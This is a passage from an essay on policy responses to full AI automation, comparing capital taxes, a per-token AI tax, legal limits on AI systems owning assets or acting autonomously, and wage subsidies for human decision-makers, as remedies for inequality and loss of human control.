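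They don't describe the political gym in much detail. They rely mainly on people's power to destroy things, and hope people can have enough of it to demand a say but not enough to ruin the world. That range seems very narrow. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it before it becomes a threat.

The gym comparison also leaves out that rulers often gain from keeping citizens weak, whereas hardly anyone gains from keeping other people unfit. Citizens would probably have to secure their new powers while the state still needed their taxes and labour. Trammell and Patel warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default, so their argument is better read as a reason to prepare than as a forecast.

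### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, which might take nothing from the first $1 million and several per cent a year from everything above $1 billion. In theory, a progressive tax on spending would have a similar effect, since people invest in order to spend eventually. But the rich could put off spending if they expected a later government to lower the tax. Trammell and Patel also think that only redistributing capital itself will keep power widely spread. If equal incomes were the only goal, they write, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds. That would be the most extreme case of the shifted burden, because everyone would depend on the state for everything.

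A capital tax discourages saving, which would do more harm after full automation than it does now. Growth today depends mainly on better technology, but in a fully automated economy it would also depend on how much people saved. If a tax reduced growth from 20% to 15% a year, the economy would be about a third smaller after ten years than without the tax. Trammell and Patel would accept such a cost, because they see hardly any other way to limit inequality.

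They think large inheritances are especially good to tax. People on average care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves, and about half of inherited wealth is left over because someone died sooner than planned. Taxing it should therefore do less to discourage saving. The state could use some of the revenue to add to small inheritances or to give every baby a starting sum.

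The bigger obstacle is that owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are but puts all her new investment in the other country. She will have twice as much capital there as in the first country after around a decade if her return is 5%, and after no more than a year if it is 100%. New technology might also let factories run in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

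Land can't move, so a land tax avoids this problem, but it can't raise enough money. If an acre earns $1,000 a year, nobody will want to own it once the tax is $1,200. Taxes on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is a small share of the world's income. Trammell and Patel conclude that governments would have to agree on a global capital tax. They have only a tenuous hope that AI will make agreement easier by detecting countries that cheat and making threats to punish them credible.

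A capital tax might also help at the late stage if governments could agree on one. It could recover some of the wealth that goes to AI-run organisations by taxing them as owners. Its effect on human control would depend on whether the state passed the revenue on to citizens as capital, which would give them assets of their own, or kept it, which would make the state less dependent on them.

### Taxing the use of AI

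Irwin and colleagues want to tax AI where people use it. Developers usually bill customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. With a 10% "token tax", a developer that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country. Countries without AI companies could therefore collect revenue, and a developer couldn't avoid the tax by running its models in a tax haven.

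The companies that run the data centres would check each developer's token count against their own records. If this failed, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the inside of the model. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only inspection would work with current techniques, and it means asking companies to reveal valuable secrets.

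A company could also run an open model on its own computers, where no supplier would count the tokens. To catch such companies, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips. The tax faces political obstacles as well. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Developers might pass the tax on to their customers, which could price out the poorest users.

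To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to make something else. The freight company's planning system would be exempt, so the tax would not slow the company's dismissal of its planners.

The exemption would matter even more at the late stage. Suppose developers sell $100 billion worth of AI services a year, and households buy 70% of them. A 10% tax on household purchases raises $7 billion. If sales grow to $1 trillion but households buy only 5%, the tax raises $5 billion. Irwin and colleagues designed the tax for a period when people earn less from work but still do most of the consuming. They don't address a later economy in which AI systems do both the work and the consuming, where a state would have to decide how much of the AI capital itself to take.

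### Limits on what AI systems may own and do

Limits on AI agents have almost the opposite strengths. Kulveit and colleagues discuss laws that would require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems' autonomy in some fields, as well as their right to own assets or take part in markets. Such laws wouldn't make people more equal, since one billionaire could own every AI company without violating a ban on AI systems owning property. But they address the late stage directly, because they require every asset to have a human owner or let a human refuse critical decisions.

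But these limits cost more to obey as AI improves. If human approval costs a freight company $100,000 a year and the fine for skipping it is $1 million, the company will probably comply. If slow approvals later lose it $5 million in business, it may prefer to pay the fine, or hire someone to sign everything without reading it. Similarly, a country that gives up some of AI's benefits may protect its own citizens, but the strongest economies could then be the ones whose people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect the limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, which might still give people time to develop something better.

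Davidson has a different objection, which is that keeping humans in charge would be a mistake once there was strong evidence that AI was deeply aligned, because human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent. Without such evidence, he would want a human to be the ultimate owner of any AI-run company. So he and Kulveit disagree more about when to lift this limit than about whether to have it.

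Kulveit and colleagues also suggest spending revenue from AI taxes on human participation in important sectors, which could help with both problems. If the state paid part of freight planners' wages, some people would keep their jobs, and the industry would keep the skills it would need to take decisions back from AI. The subsidy would have to grow as AI planners got better. It would also work only if the human planners had real authority, because paying people just to watch a screen would reduce inequality a little without preserving any control.

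### What this means for having one theory

A remedy that helps at one stage may fail or do harm at the other. Yearly payments may make people more equal while weakening their influence over the state, and a ban on AI property may protect human control while leaving nearly all the wealth with a few people. This doesn't prove that the two stages involve different wrongs, since one disease may require two drugs that interact badly. A shared remedy wouldn't prove that the wrongs are the same either, since one drug may treat two unrelated diseases.

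The conflict shows that a single theory would have to prioritise giving people more say, if having too little say is the wrong common to both stages. Such a theory would favour capital with real voting rights rather than cash, and planners with real authority rather than planners who only sign off on decisions.

But relieving poverty matters as well as giving people a say. A driver who can't pay this month's rent needs money now, even if the payment makes him more dependent on the state. Young's definition covers both domination and deprivation, but on its own it doesn't tell a government how much future control to risk to relieve poverty today. The choice is easier early on, because a state that still needs its workers can make cash payments and start handing out capital at the same time.
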